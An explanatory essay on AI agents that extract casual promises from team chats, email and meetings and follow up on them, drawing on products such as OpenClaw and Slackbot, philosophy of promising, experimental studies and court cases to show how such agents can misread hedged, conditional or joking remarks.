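# AI agents that hold people to their stated commitments

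## What an agent that follows up on people's promises does

AI agents that hold people to their stated commitments are programs that read or listen to ordinary conversation in team chats, emails and meetings, notice when someone says they will do something, and follow up later. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, made these agents practical because people rarely phrase promises in a fixed way.

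Unlike older reminder software, these agents don't wait for a request. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. According to its manual page *Inferred commitments*, the agent schedules a task when a user says "Remind me at 3 PM", but it may also check in after an interview if the user only mentioned "I have an interview tomorrow".

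Checking in after an interview is harmless enough. It gets more awkward when the remark concerns something another person is waiting for. Suppose that Maya and Tom work together, and that in their team's channel Maya tells Tom:

(a) "I'll send you the budget figures by noon tomorrow."

(b) "I'll try to look at your draft this week."

(c) "We should get lunch soon."

A shared agent is listening. Maya is the promisor, the person who says she will do something, and Tom is the promisee, the person she says it to and would owe it to. Her remarks are casual promises in the loose sense of statements about what she will do, made in ordinary conversation without a contract or formal acceptance. Tom would probably plan his afternoon around the first remark and forget the third by the end of the day. Software that turns conversation into tasks may lose that difference.

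### From a remark to a follow-up

The agent first needs access to the conversation through chat messages, email or call audio. Software then picks out statements and stores them as commitments with an owner and a due time, a step called extraction. Remark (a) is easy to extract. Maya is the owner, Tom is the recipient, the budget figures are what she promised, and the deadline is noon tomorrow. Remark (b) has an owner and a rough deadline, but Maya has promised only to try. Remark (c) has "we" as its owner and no date.

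A program that organises commitments by due date needs a date even when the person hasn't given one. Kolleno makes software that helps businesses collect unpaid invoices. According to its *AI detection of promise to pays explained*, the software looks through customers' emails for promises to pay and takes the date from phrases like "by next Tuesday". If the customer gives no clear date, it assumes seven days. That default is sensible for an invoice, but applied to (c), it would mean that Maya owed Tom lunch within a week.

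An agent can look for things to follow up on without the people in the conversation seeing it do so. In OpenClaw's feature, after the agent replied to a message, a second run of the language model could start in the background with its tools switched off. It read the recent exchange, looked only for possible follow-ups and wrote nothing in the visible chat. When it found a high-confidence candidate, OpenClaw stored the channel, a "due window", a short suggested message and some technical details about the session.

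The record's contents matter because the agent may later have nothing else to go by. OpenClaw's follow-up step used the suggested message and the stored details, but not the original conversation. A record of (b) could by then have become "ask Maya about Tom's draft", without the word "try". The email tool Cunplo instead links every promise on its list to the message it came from, so a reader can at least check the original (Foroudian 2026, *Cunplo tracks email commitments*).

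Next the agent has to find out whether Maya did what she said. In debt collection this is fairly simple, since a payment shows up in the accounts. Kolleno's *How the AI task manager handles promises to pay* describes how the collector's task moves to a waiting list until the promised date while the software monitors the promise. The software can then assign staff to ask the customer for a new commitment. If the customer has paid, nothing further happens unless the business has written a rule for it.

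Budget figures leave no such trace. Maya may have emailed them or read them to Tom over the phone, and an agent that sees only the team channel would count her as late. Some tools rely on a proxy instead. Follow-Through searches a user's inbox overnight and sends a list each morning at eight. Its founder explains in Product Hunt's *Follow-Through* listing that replying to the email closes the item. A reply is often a good sign that somebody has dealt with the matter. But "Sorry, I won't get to this today" is also a reply, and a tool that checked only for a reply would count the promise as kept.

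OpenClaw hardly attempted to record whether people kept their promises. Each record had one of five statuses: pending, sent, dismissed, snoozed or expired. None of them meant that a promise had been kept or broken. The software could track whether it had asked about something, but it had no field for the answer.

The agent's last step is to act on the commitment. OpenClaw checks at regular intervals whether anything needs doing, a routine its developers call the heartbeat. At the first heartbeat after a commitment fell due, the model could either send one check-in message or drop the matter without sending anything. The developers also built in a delay of at least one heartbeat so that nobody would mention an interview and immediately be asked about it.

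### Levels of enforcement

An agent's possible responses to a missed promise fall into four levels of increasing severity. A single check-in message is near the mild end.

| Level | What the agent does | Noon has passed and Tom has no figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Stores the promise where someone can look it up | The entry turns overdue |
| Reminding | Sends the promisor a message | Maya gets a private note |
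| Reporting | Tells somebody else about the failure | Tom's or Maya's manager hears of it |
| Penalising | Attaches a cost to the failure | Maya loses money, a good rating or access to something |

Recording belongs on the list, mild as it looks, because it makes lateness possible. *Meet the new Slack*, a marketing piece from Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, describes a meeting that ends with no notes, after which, "since nothing's written down, nothing's late". Salesforce means this as a complaint, but it also fairly describes the leeway people have when they talk without a record.

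In practice the levels overlap, usually because of who can read what. A reminder that the agent posts in the team channel is also a report, because Tom and everyone else can see it. OpenClaw's rule was that a follow-up stayed in the channel where the remark was made, which protects the speaker in a private chat but would show the reminder to all twelve colleagues who heard a remark in a group channel. Similarly, an overdue entry that only Maya can open is an item on her to-do list, but if her manager can open it too, it is also a report on her, even though no one sent a message. A product's description therefore needs to cover who can read the agent's messages and records, as well as what the agent sends.

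### Whom the agent works for

The other half depends on the agent's principal, the party it acts for. This could be the person who made the promise, the person it was made to, or the employer of one or both of them.

If the agent is Maya's own assistant, an entry for (b) is a note to herself, and if the software misread her, she can delete it in a few seconds. If the agent is Tom's, the same entry becomes something he is waiting for, and Maya receives a demand in his name that he might have been too polite or too uninterested to make himself. An employer's agent adds a third party who was not in the conversation. If Tom found the budget figures elsewhere and told Maya in the corridor not to bother, their manager will still see a missed deadline unless somebody updates the record.

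Some products don't fit neatly under one of these. Follow-Through's morning list includes both what the user has promised and what other people have promised the user, so the user is the promisor on some lines and the promisee on others. A listening agent in a shared channel is even harder to place, because Maya and Tom both use it and their employer probably pays for it.

### What current products do

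OpenClaw's feature, which no longer exists, was the most cautious of the three considered here. It was off unless the user switched it on, and by default it delivered at most three follow-ups per agent session in any 24 hours. It also had less to do with promises than its name suggests. In one of the developers' examples, a user mentions being exhausted, and the agent may later ask about their sleep. In another, the agent itself promises to come back once something has changed. OpenClaw documents four kinds of record (event check-in, deadline check, care check-in and open loop), of which the deadline check comes closest to remark (a).

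The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* include the line "Retire inferred follow-up commitments", which refers to commitments inferred from conversation. OpenClaw no longer creates or delivers them, and its documentation describes the feature as a discontinued experiment. The only remaining commands inspect and clear old records. The same release notes list a change to "reinforce follow-through on promised agent work", which concerns the agent's own promises.

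OpenClaw's current follow-ups depend on explicit requests. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes instructions such as "when someone mentions the launch checklist, remind me to confirm the rollback owner". Only an owner of the agent can create one. By default, it fires at most three times, at least 24 hours apart, and expires after 90 days. The owner can also cancel it, but the software never infers a cancellation from conversation.

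In *Memory architecture*, OpenClaw's developers write that "anti-nagging is structural", meaning that it relies on fixed limits in the code rather than on the language model's tact. They cite two benchmarks to support this newer design. TriggerBench found that models get worse at remembering to act as a conversation grows, and can start reminding people every time. ProEvent found that systems which act unprompted often do so too much and handle cancelled events badly. These results are at least as strong an argument against the design the developers retired, because an agent that infers promises from conversation also has to notice when later conversation makes a promise out of date, and these results suggest models are poor at that.

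Cunplo relies on a person's approval where OpenClaw used a confidence threshold. As Foroudian described it in November 2026, the tool has read-only access to Gmail and Outlook accounts, searches them for promises and suggests entries, each with an owner and a due date. An entry becomes official only once the user approves it. It then goes into a ledger shared with the rest of the team. The tool can also search old mail for promises that are still outstanding.

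The approval step presumably filters out a lot of nonsense, but it does less to protect Maya, because approval comes from the user whose inbox Cunplo is searching. If that user is Tom, he decides whether Maya's sentence goes into the ledger as a promise. Foroudian lists "Please get back to us on this" among the phrases the software detects, but that is a request. The person who receives such an email may end up owning a commitment without having agreed to anything.

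Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, works from what people say in meetings. Salesforce announced its meeting features on March 31, 2026, and the journalist David Barry describes how they work in *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* The Slack desktop app picks up the sound on the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the call. The meeting can be on Zoom, Google Meet or huddles, Slack's own audio calls. The software picks out decisions and action items, posts a summary in Slack when the call ends, and then passes next steps to Salesforce's customer records. According to Slack's *AI meeting note taker*, Slackbot can also turn notes into assigned tasks and reminders.

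Salesforce stresses that users must turn on the meeting feature themselves. But Barry points out that this leaves out the other people on the call, who may not be told that software is logging their words in a system their manager can read. Slack keeps paying customers' data indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. According to Slack's help pages, a channel can also be set to start AI notes automatically for every huddle. A team that turns this setting on no longer has to decide at each meeting whether to have a record. Several of the people Barry interviewed expect this to change how employees talk.

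These products record promises and remind people to keep them. None of their published descriptions mentions a penalty for breaking a casual promise, or an alert to a manager when somebody misses one. Cunplo's team ledger and Slackbot's logs come closest to reporting, since people other than the person who made the promise can read them. Kolleno's software is more persistent, but it follows up on customers' promises to pay money they already owe.

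Penalties are well established in other settings. Lenders add late fees and pass accounts to collectors. With a commitment contract, a person stakes money on reaching a personal goal, such as giving up smoking, and forfeits it on failure. Gig platforms, which assign rides and deliveries through an app, can lower a worker's rating or close the account. Any prediction of how an agent with the power to penalise would affect people has to start from settings like these. The comparison needs care, because in each of them the person agreed to something beforehand. The borrower took the loan, the smoker chose the stake, and the driver accepted the platform's terms, however grudgingly, whereas Maya only said that they should get lunch and had not agreed to any such terms.

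## When a casual remark counts as a promise

Maya probably didn't promise Tom lunch, even if an agent has recorded that she did. Anyone who builds such an agent has to decide, at least roughly, which remarks count as promises, and philosophers have never agreed on a test. They mainly disagree about why promises bind people, but the answer affects which of Maya's remarks Tom could fairly hold her to.

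### Promises, predictions and plans

People can talk about what they will do in several ways that use almost the same words. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) distinguishes them with an example about an anti-war demonstration. The organiser has hired a coach and asks a friend whether to keep a seat free. He hasn't decided but thinks he will probably go, and tells her so. This is a prediction, so he has to be sincere and have reasonable grounds for it, and he should warn her if it turns out to be wrong, but he has no duty to go on the march.

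Suppose instead that he decides to go and tells her. If he only states this intention, his duties are much the same, and a timely warning is still enough. If he promises to go, a warning is no longer enough, and he has to turn up.

Stating a plan, like stating an intention, does not by itself make a promise, even when someone else cares a great deal about the plan. Owens borrows an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells a house, keeps the empty lot next door and tells the buyer he intends to build his own home there. Several years later, he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. The buyer will be furious, but Owens thinks the seller need not have wronged anybody if he was sincere at the time and made no promise.

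At eleven o'clock, Maya realises that the budget figures won't be ready by noon. If she only told Tom that she intended to have them ready, a quick message is all he can ask for. If she promised, the message is considerate, but she still owes him the figures unless he releases her from the promise. An agent that stores only an owner and a due time would show the same overdue entry in both cases.

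Speakers can also make clear that they are stating a decision, not making a promise. Owens points out that it makes sense to say "I've decided to go, so do plan on giving me a ride, but I'm not promising". The listener can still plan around the statement, but if she doesn't go, he can't complain that she broke her word.

### Promising as a speech act

*What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) gives the best-known checklist for promises: nine conditions that together make an utterance a sincere promise. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as ordering, apologising or promising. Some of the conditions apply to almost any serious talk. The two people must understand the language, nobody can be joking or acting in a play, and the speaker can't be under threat.

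The remaining conditions are more specific to promising. The speaker has to say that she will do something in the future. The listener has to want it done, and she has to believe that he does, which separates a promise from a threat. It must not be obvious that she would do it anyway. Searle remarks that a happily married man who promises not to leave his wife next week will probably alarm her. The speaker has to intend to do what she says, although for insincere promises Searle requires only that she take responsibility for intending it. Above all, she has to intend her words to put her under an obligation, and to intend the listener to recognise this from the words' conventional meaning.

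Maya's remark about the budget figures easily meets most of these conditions. She names her own future act, and Tom presumably wants the figures, but nothing in the channel shows whether she meant to put herself under an obligation. As for Tom's draft, she can have promised at most to try. The remark about lunch fails one of the first conditions, because "we" includes Tom, and Searle notes that nobody can promise that another person will do something.

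Kissine (2008), in *From predictions to promises*, objects that most promises don't depend on a rule attached to the words. A person can say "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow" and add "I can't promise, though". After "I promise that I'll proof-read your paper", the same addition makes sense only as a retraction. So the obligation can't be part of what "I'll" means. Kissine argues that listeners infer it by default, because the speaker expresses a firm intention and the listener comes to believe it will be carried out and may act on that belief. The inference fails if both know that the listener doesn't believe the speaker or doesn't care. In one of Kissine's examples, a speaker says "I'll write those letters tomorrow" and the listener asks what makes her think he cares, so she hasn't committed herself to anything.

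Searle has a reply, since he limited his analysis to explicit promises and set aside hints and elliptical ones. He also accepted that context often shows which act a speaker is performing. This answers the objection but makes the analysis less useful as a filter for software. Maya never says "I promise", so software using Searle's list would still have to rely on context to tell which of her remarks are promises.

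Kissine describes research by Mant and Perner in which six- and seven-year-olds judged children who had failed to go to the swimming pool. They saw no moral difference between a child who had agreed to meet another child there and one who had only mentioned that she was going. An agent that extracts every sentence beginning with "I'll" as a commitment makes much the same mistake.

Searle and Owens agree that nobody can promise by accident. Searle's example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry a woman, though she thought he had, because he never meant to promise. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, whose view Owens discusses, held that people make a valid promise whenever others can reasonably read their behaviour as showing an intention to be bound. Owens answers with a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is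 standing in for his fiancée. Surely he may still marry his fiancée the next day. But software has access only to what Maya wrote, not to what she meant, so it has little choice but to apply something like Atiyah's test, and sooner or later it will record a promise she never intended to make.

### Expectations that a speaker invites

Another approach starts with Tom's expectations. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts two explanations of why people must keep their word. Many philosophers appeal to a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair social practice. Scanlon developed the view, shared by others, that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. On this view, Maya wrongs Tom if she doesn't send the figures, whether or not she also harms the practice of promising.

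Scanlon's central rule, Principle F, has six conditions. In plain terms, Maya must send the figures if she deliberately led Tom to expect them, knew he wanted to be sure of getting them, spoke in order to assure him and had good reason to think she had succeeded. Both of them must also know all this about each other. She no longer has to send the figures if Tom releases her or if she has some special justification. Unlike Searle and Owens, Scanlon doesn't require Maya to intend to take on an obligation.

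The conversation around a remark therefore matters a great deal. If Tom wrote "I need these for a one o'clock meeting" and Maya answered with her sentence about noon, all the conditions are probably met. If she offered figures he had never asked about, they may not be. Tom can expect Maya to try with the draft. He wasn't looking for assurance about lunch, and she gave none.

Critics have long complained that this kind of theory is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains the problem through the promisee's reasons for trust. If Tom asks why he should expect the figures, the natural answer is that Maya promised them and so is obliged to send them. But according to Scanlon, she is obliged only because Tom already expects them, so he can't give her obligation as his reason for expecting them.

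There are at least two ways to solve this problem. Kolodny and Wallace add the social practice of promising back to the theory. Tom expects the figures because people generally keep promises, and once he expects them, Maya would wrong him in particular by not sending them. Roth tries to do without the practice. People who intend to take a walk normally believe, without needing evidence, that they will take it. Roth suggests that a promisee accepts a promise by intending that the promisor perform, and so believes in the same way that the promisor will. This keeps more of Scanlon's theory, but it is odd to say that Tom intends something only Maya can do, so the social practice seems the more natural repair.

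Owens has a different objection, which is harder to answer. Suppose someone will enjoy a party only if a certain guest stays away. The guest tells her that he would love to come, but a doctor has said that a vaccine will keep him in bed for 48 hours. This gives her more assurance than most promises would. Yet if the doctor is wrong, the guest is free to go to the party, perhaps after warning her. If assurance created the obligation, it is hard to see why he would be free to go.

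### Authority over somebody else's action

Owens concludes that promisees want something besides information. When a driver promises a passenger a lift home, the passenger gets to decide whether the driver has to provide it. He can insist on the lift even if his reason is bad or the long walk would do him good. Owens calls the interest in having this say an authority interest, and argues that promising exists to serve it. A warning therefore isn't enough, because a driver who kept the right to change his mind would not have given the passenger any say.

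The transfer requires the promisor to choose to give up some control over what she does and the promisee to accept that control, although his silence usually counts as acceptance. So Maya's remark about the figures is a promise if she meant to give Tom that control and he didn't refuse it. She may say "I'll try" to help while keeping the decision for herself. It would be strange to think that either of them had acquired a right to demand lunch.

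Owens also describes a driver who happily says that he will give someone a lift but refuses to promise, because he hates being in another person's power. A passenger who knows him well may avoid pressing for a promise, since resentment could make him less likely to show up. An agent that stores the driver's remark as a promise treats the passenger as having the power over him that he refused to give. If Owens is right about people like this, the passenger may also lose the lift as a result.

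One objection is that many promisees have no use for this authority. In Scanlon's example, a mother promises her daughter a sewing machine, but the daughter doesn't want one and accepts only to avoid giving offence. Owens replies that promising is a tool with many uses, and that the theory explains why the tool exists, not why a particular person uses it. That seems fair. Tom probably just wants the budget figures, but he could still have the right to insist on them.

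The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder problem raised by James Taylor. People feel bound by promises to the dead, but the dead can't demand anything. Albrecht has suggested that a promisor can sometimes accept a promise on behalf of someone who can't, but only if the promisor is already responsible for that person. This works better for a parent's promise to a small child than for a promise at a stranger's deathbed.

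### What people count as a broken promise

People have often started to plan around a promise by the time it is broken. If Tom changes his plans because he expects Maya to do what she said, he is relying on her. Judith Jarvis Thomson put reliance at the centre of her theory, treating a promise as an invitation to rely on the person who makes it. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (*Commitment and communication*, 2020) tested whether ordinary people care more about reliance or about exact wording.

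Their first study used two stories. In one, Jack asks Ben to pay back the €200 he lent him, explaining that he can't pay the rent due on Monday without it. Ben answers, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back", but pays on Thursday, three days too late. In the other, Alexis is going away for three weeks and tells Bonnie that her plants need water every four to five days. Bonnie says, "No problem, I will water them", but goes only once.

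Ben and Bonnie have both done what they literally said. The researchers called this version "enriched" because the listener has to fill in the deadline or the schedule from context. In the "explicit" version, Ben adds "before Monday" and Bonnie adds "every four days". In a third version, "explicit but not relied on", the speakers are just as explicit, but nobody needs them to be so exact because the rent isn't due until Friday or the plants need water only once.

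Each participant read one version, then rated from 0 to 5 how far they agreed that the speaker owed an apology, that they would rely on the speaker in future, and that the speaker had failed to live up to the promise. The researchers analysed answers from 255 North Americans, of whom 81 read an explicit version, 96 an enriched one, and 78 one in which nobody relied on the exact words.

People were much less willing to trust the speaker again, and much more inclined to say that a promise had been broken, when the listener was relying on what the speaker had said. This was true in both the explicit and enriched versions, which did not differ significantly on either measure, though the difference for the broken promise was close to significant (p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off). The plant story showed the same pattern for apologies. The result was less clear in the rent story, where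 readers thought Ben owed more of an apology when he had named the day and Jack needed the money than when Jack didn't need it so soon. The enriched version fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

An agent that compared literal words with later events would mark Ben's vague promise as kept, since he did pay, and Bonnie's promise to water the plants every four days as broken, even when they had needed water only once. Most readers leaned the other way in both cases. But Jack tells Ben about the rent in the same conversation, so a careful agent could find the deadline there. It couldn't if Jack had mentioned the rent on the phone the week before.

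The second study, with 294 participants, tested promises that were implied rather than stated. In one scenario, Thomas invites James to a party where everybody has to bring food. James says, "Sure, I'll be there!" but brings nothing. In another, Andrea asks Jen to check her thesis, which is due in three days. Jen replies, "I have some free time tomorrow", but returns it a day after the deadline. Participants found these speakers about as unreliable as speakers who had explicitly said they would bring food or read the thesis, but were somewhat more likely to say a promise had been broken when it was explicit. The apology results are uncertain because the paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about whether an implied promise differed from an explicit one that nobody relied on.

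The third study replaced the written stories with a silent-film-style clip and a comic strip, and the two produced different results. In the clip, a man at a café points to his laptop on his way to the restroom. His companion says, "You can leave it here", but then ignores the laptop. Reliance made no significant difference to whether viewers would trust the companion or thought he had broken a promise. Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that their change to the scene was too subtle. In the version meant to remove reliance, two other friends were sitting at the table, but neither had offered to watch the laptop.

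In the comic strip, it is raining, and a man leaving the office tells his colleague that he will "fetch something". He comes back with one umbrella. Readers trusted him about as little as they trusted a man who said he would fetch two and also brought one. But they were more likely to say that a promise had been broken when the man had explicitly promised two umbrellas and his colleague didn't need the second than when he had only implied it and his colleague did. People's judgments about whether a promise was broken seem to depend more on the spoken words than their trust does.

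These are everyday remarks between friends, students and colleagues, so the findings apply to casual promises better than most evidence does. However, the participants were judging strangers in stories, not people who had let them down personally. The stories also varied reliance and harm together, because breaking the promise harmed the listener when he had relied on it and did little or no harm when he hadn't. Some participants may have been reacting only to Jack's unpaid rent. Failing to find a difference between explicit and implied promises also doesn't show that they are equivalent.

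In a later thesis, *How we rely on each other*, Bonalumi (2022) found that people see others as committed even without a promise. Effort put into a shared activity had this effect, as did a history of doing it together successfully. If Maya has sent Tom the figures every month for two years, he may reasonably count on them this month even though she hasn't promised them, but an agent that looks only for explicit promises would have nothing to record.

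### What people do after promising

What people say about promises in stories may differ from what they do when keeping one costs money. Ederer and Stremitzer (2018), in *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping*, had 107 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a game in anonymous pairs. Each player first sent a message that either promised to be generous or declined to promise. A computer delivered some messages and dropped others, then chose one player to decide. This player could keep $14 and leave the partner nothing, or take $10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of $12.

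Among players who had promised, 49 per cent kept their word when the partner had promised too, and 45 per cent did so when no message had arrived. That difference was too small to mean much, so people didn't need a promise in return to feel bound. But only 21 per cent kept their word when the partner had openly declined to promise. Tom's own remarks could therefore affect how far Maya feels bound by hers, and an agent that stores each promise as a separate entry would not record that connection.

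The students also treated promises as something that could be partly kept. In a second version of the game, they could also give a quarter, half or three-quarters of the full amount. Of those who had promised, 62 per cent gave at least some money, compared with 44 per cent in the all-or-nothing version. The average amount given hardly rose, because more people gave a little and fewer gave everything. An agent that can mark a promise only as kept or broken will have trouble classifying cases like that of a colleague who sends half the promised figures on time.

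Ederer and Stremitzer also tested whether it mattered if the promise reached the other person. It made no significant difference in the all-or-nothing game. In the version with partial giving, 73 per cent of promisors gave something if their partner had received the promise, compared with 53 per cent if the partner had not. The average amount was also lower when the promise had not arrived, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is modest support for the idea that a promise depends partly on the other person receiving it. If Maya writes her remark in a busy channel and Tom never sees it, she may well feel less bound by it, but the agent's record will be the same as if he had.

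The results also bear on the philosophical argument. Players who had made no promise were rarely generous, and they were not significantly more so when their partner might still have been hoping for something. Expectations alone seem to have had little effect, which is a problem for the view that a promise matters only because of the expectations it creates. But the test was weak, because very few players gave without having promised. The promises were also far from casual, since the students picked a ready-made sentence containing the words "I promise".

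### What courts look at

Courts sometimes hear disputes in which a listener took as a promise what the speaker meant only as talk. In English law, a contract requires an intention to create legal relations. Judges mostly decide whether that intention existed by asking what a reasonable person in the listener's position would have understood. This is closer to Atiyah's test than to Searle's. According to Joseph Raz, whom Owens cites, the law may have good reason to enforce some accidental promises, because this makes proof easier and prevents abuse.

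In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a civil servant was returning to his post in Ceylon while his wife stayed in England for her health. He promised to send her £30 a month until she could join him. The marriage later broke down and she sued for the money. The Court of Appeal held that there was no contract. Lord Justice Atkin compared their arrangement to an agreement to go for a walk or an offer of hospitality, and said that husbands and wives don't normally intend such arrangements to have legal consequences.

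Software could easily have extracted the husband's promise in *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), which had an amount, a recipient and a schedule, but it would have missed the state of the marriage. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the husband had already left, and the couple were settling their affairs at arm's length when he agreed in writing to transfer the house to his wife once the mortgage was paid. The court held him to it. A remark can also be a real promise without being a contract. The husband in *Balfour* owed nothing in law, but he may well have owed his wife the money as a matter of ordinary decency, which the court did not decide.

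*Blue v Ashley* (2017) concerned an offer made in a London pub. Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, was drinking with the consultant Jeffrey Blue and several bankers when he said he would pay Blue £15 million if Blue could get the company's share price, then about £4, to £8. The price passed £8 a little over a year later, and Blue eventually sued. Mr Justice Leggatt found that nobody present could reasonably have taken the offer seriously. The bankers had thought it was a joke. The meeting had nothing to do with Blue's pay, the offer set no deadline, and it made little commercial sense, since Blue had no obvious way to double the price.

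Ashley's sentence looks like a clear commitment when written down, with a named person, a sum and a measurable condition. The evidence that it was banter came from the pub, the drink, the laughter and the reason for the meeting. A transcript might include the laughter if the software labels it, but is unlikely to show that everyone else at the table thought the offer was absurd.

In *South West Terminal v Achter* (2023), a judge in Saskatchewan, Canada, held that a farmer had accepted a contract by texting a thumbs-up emoji. A grain buyer had spoken to the farmer, Chris Achter, by phone, then drew up and signed a contract for 86 tonnes of flax and texted him a photograph of it, asking him to confirm. Achter replied with the emoji. When delivery was due in November, the price had more than doubled and no flax arrived. Achter said he had meant only that he had received the message, but the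 judge awarded the buyer about C$82,000. A majority of the province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024, with one judge dissenting on whether an emoji could count as the signature the law required. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in 2025.

A thumbs-up emoji alone is weak evidence of agreement, because people also use it to mean "seen" or to end a conversation. The history between the two businesses persuaded the trial judge. Achter had answered earlier contracts with texts such as "ok" and "yup", and had then delivered the grain. An agent that saw only the last exchange would have to guess whether Achter had agreed. It might do better with a longer message history, but it would still need the delivery records to know that "yup" had meant a sale.

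Promissory estoppel is a legal doctrine that can protect people who act on a promise that falls short of a contract. In the United States, a court may enforce such a promise if the person who made it should have expected the other person to act on it, the other person did so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court can also limit the remedy, for instance to what the person lost by relying on the promise. Lawyers often trace the idea to *Ricketts v Scothorn* (1898), in which a grandfather in Nebraska gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work. She quit her job as a bookkeeper, and after his death the court made his estate pay, although she had given him nothing in return.

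English courts apply the doctrine more narrowly. In the *High Trees* case (1947), a landlord had agreed to halve the rent on a block of London flats that stood largely empty during the war. Mr Justice Denning said that the landlord could not have gone back on this agreement and claimed the full rent for those years. But a promisee in England can generally use promissory estoppel only as a defence, so the granddaughter would have had a much harder time suing on it.

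An agent reading the transcript would miss the most important fact in such a case, because people usually act in reliance on a promise later and outside the transcript. The granddaughter's resignation was not in her grandfather's note. Similarly, if Tom reads Maya's message and moves a client meeting to one o'clock, he may change his own calendar without telling her. Maya may then not know that her promise matters far more to him than it did when she made it.

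## How an agent should read hedged and polite statements

Maya's remark about the budget figures is easier to interpret than most of what people say about their plans. People often hedge to signal less than full commitment. An agent that keeps the verb and the date but drops the hedge will record a stronger promise than the speaker made. When Lilach Bullock, a marketer, compared 20 AI call summaries with the recordings, she found that one had turned "maybe next quarter" into a firm commitment with a date. One person's informal check can't establish an error rate, but the mistake is typical of a literal reader.

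| Kind of remark | Example | What the speaker takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge of effort | "I'll try to look at your draft this week" | An honest attempt |
| Hedge of probability | "I'll probably send it on Friday" | Usually just a sincere forecast |
| Conditional promise | "If legal signs off, I'll send the contract on Monday" | Nothing until legal signs off |
| Offer awaiting an answer | "I can do the slides if you like" | Nothing until the other person accepts |
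| Joke | "If this works, I'll eat my keyboard" | Nothing |
| Ostensible offer, made out of politeness | "You must come and stay with us some time" | Nothing that either side expects to happen |

### What "I'll try" commits a speaker to

When Maya tells Tom she'll try to look at his draft, she owes him an honest attempt, which means at least setting aside some time for it. If she opens the draft on Thursday and an emergency takes up the rest of her week, she has kept her word, even though Tom gets no comments. If she never meant to open it, she misled him. She should probably also warn him once she knows she won't get to it, since Owens thinks that even someone who merely states an intention owes that much.

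How hard she has to try depends on what they both know. If Tom has told her that he is submitting the draft on Thursday evening, glancing at it on Friday is a poor attempt. Similarly, a company that promises "reasonable efforts" to reach a result in a commercial contract breaks that promise if it doesn't try, but not merely because it fails.

An agent can rarely check any of this from a team channel. If no comments have arrived, it has reason to ask Maya how the draft is going, but not to mark her promise as broken. "I'll try" can also be a polite refusal. A guest who answers an invitation with "I'll try to make it" is often declining, and the host often knows it. It is safest for the agent to keep the word "try" in its record and treat Friday as a time to ask rather than a deadline.

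### Other hedges, conditions and jokes

The position of "probably" affects what a person has committed to. "I'll probably send it on Friday" is a forecast of both whether and when they will send it, while "I'll send it, probably on Friday" is a firm promise to send it, with an estimated date. An agent that gives each remark a single confidence score could easily treat the two alike.

To track conditional promises, an agent needs to record the condition, which ordinary task lists have no field for. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from computer science in which a commitment has six parts: the person who owes the action, the person they owe it to, the action, the condition that must hold first, the time window and the terms of release. Suppose Maya says she'll send a contract on Monday if legal signs off. A list with only an owner, a task and a date will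 show her as late on Tuesday, even if legal hasn't signed off.

An offer becomes a commitment only when the other person accepts it. If Maya says she can do the slides and Tom never replies, she hasn't committed to making them, so the agent has to read Tom's messages as well as hers.

A joke can look like a commitment once it is written down, as Mike Ashley's £15 million offer did. AI note takers preserve jokes and offhand comments that people would rarely put in the minutes, according to a New York Times article excerpted in beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026).

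### How speakers signal that they don't mean an invitation

Ostensible offers are odd because both people may act as though the offer were real. *Ostensible Invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) collected 156 examples of genuine and insincere invitations, mostly from students. In one, Ross had arranged to study with his girlfriend Cathy on a Friday night, but then accepted an invitation to go out with male friends in another city. He rang her to cancel, explained the new plan and asked, "Do you want to come?" She said, "That's all right. I'll pass."

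Both later told the researchers that Ross hadn't meant her to accept and that she had understood this. He was breaking their date while showing that he still liked her company, and she was letting him know she wasn't offended. The invitation allowed them to do this without discussing it.

Isaacs and Clark list five properties of such invitations: the speaker pretends to be sincere, both people recognise the pretence, the listener plays along, the speaker is ambivalent about the answer, and the real purpose stays unspoken. An ostensible invitation isn't a lie, because both people recognise the pretence. Ross would have deceived Cathy only if he had expected her to believe him.

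The researchers then compared 72 insincere invitations with 72 genuine ones and found seven signals that people use to show they aren't serious. This table lists six of them and where an agent would have to look for each.

| Signal | Insincere | Genuine | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something makes acceptance implausible | 44% | 7% | Knowledge of the people involved |
| The other person prompted the invitation | 75% | 19% | Earlier conversation |
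| The speaker gives no reason to come beyond courtesy | 82% | 47% | The invitation itself |
| The speaker gives up after the first hesitation or refusal | 82% | 26% | The next few messages |
| Arrangements stay vague | 69% | 8% | The invitation and the replies |
| The speaker uses words such as "I guess" or "if you want" | 42% | 19% | The invitation itself |

The seventh signal is awkward delivery, such as mumbling or avoiding eye contact. Students mentioned it in 61 per cent of the insincere invitations and far fewer of the genuine ones, but software that reads only text can't detect it.

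Hedging words are the easiest signal for software to find but one of the least informative. More than half of the insincere invitations contained none of the hedging words the researchers counted, and about a fifth of the genuine ones contained at least one. Vague arrangements distinguish the two groups much better, although that comparison uses only the 16 insincere and 40 genuine invitations where the time and place weren't already clear from the situation.

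An agent can't use these percentages to estimate how likely a vague invitation is to be insincere. The researchers asked for equal numbers of sincere and ostensible invitations, although they describe ostensible ones as rare in most situations. Most of the dialogue also came from students' memories, so some hedges may reflect how they think an insincere invitation should sound.

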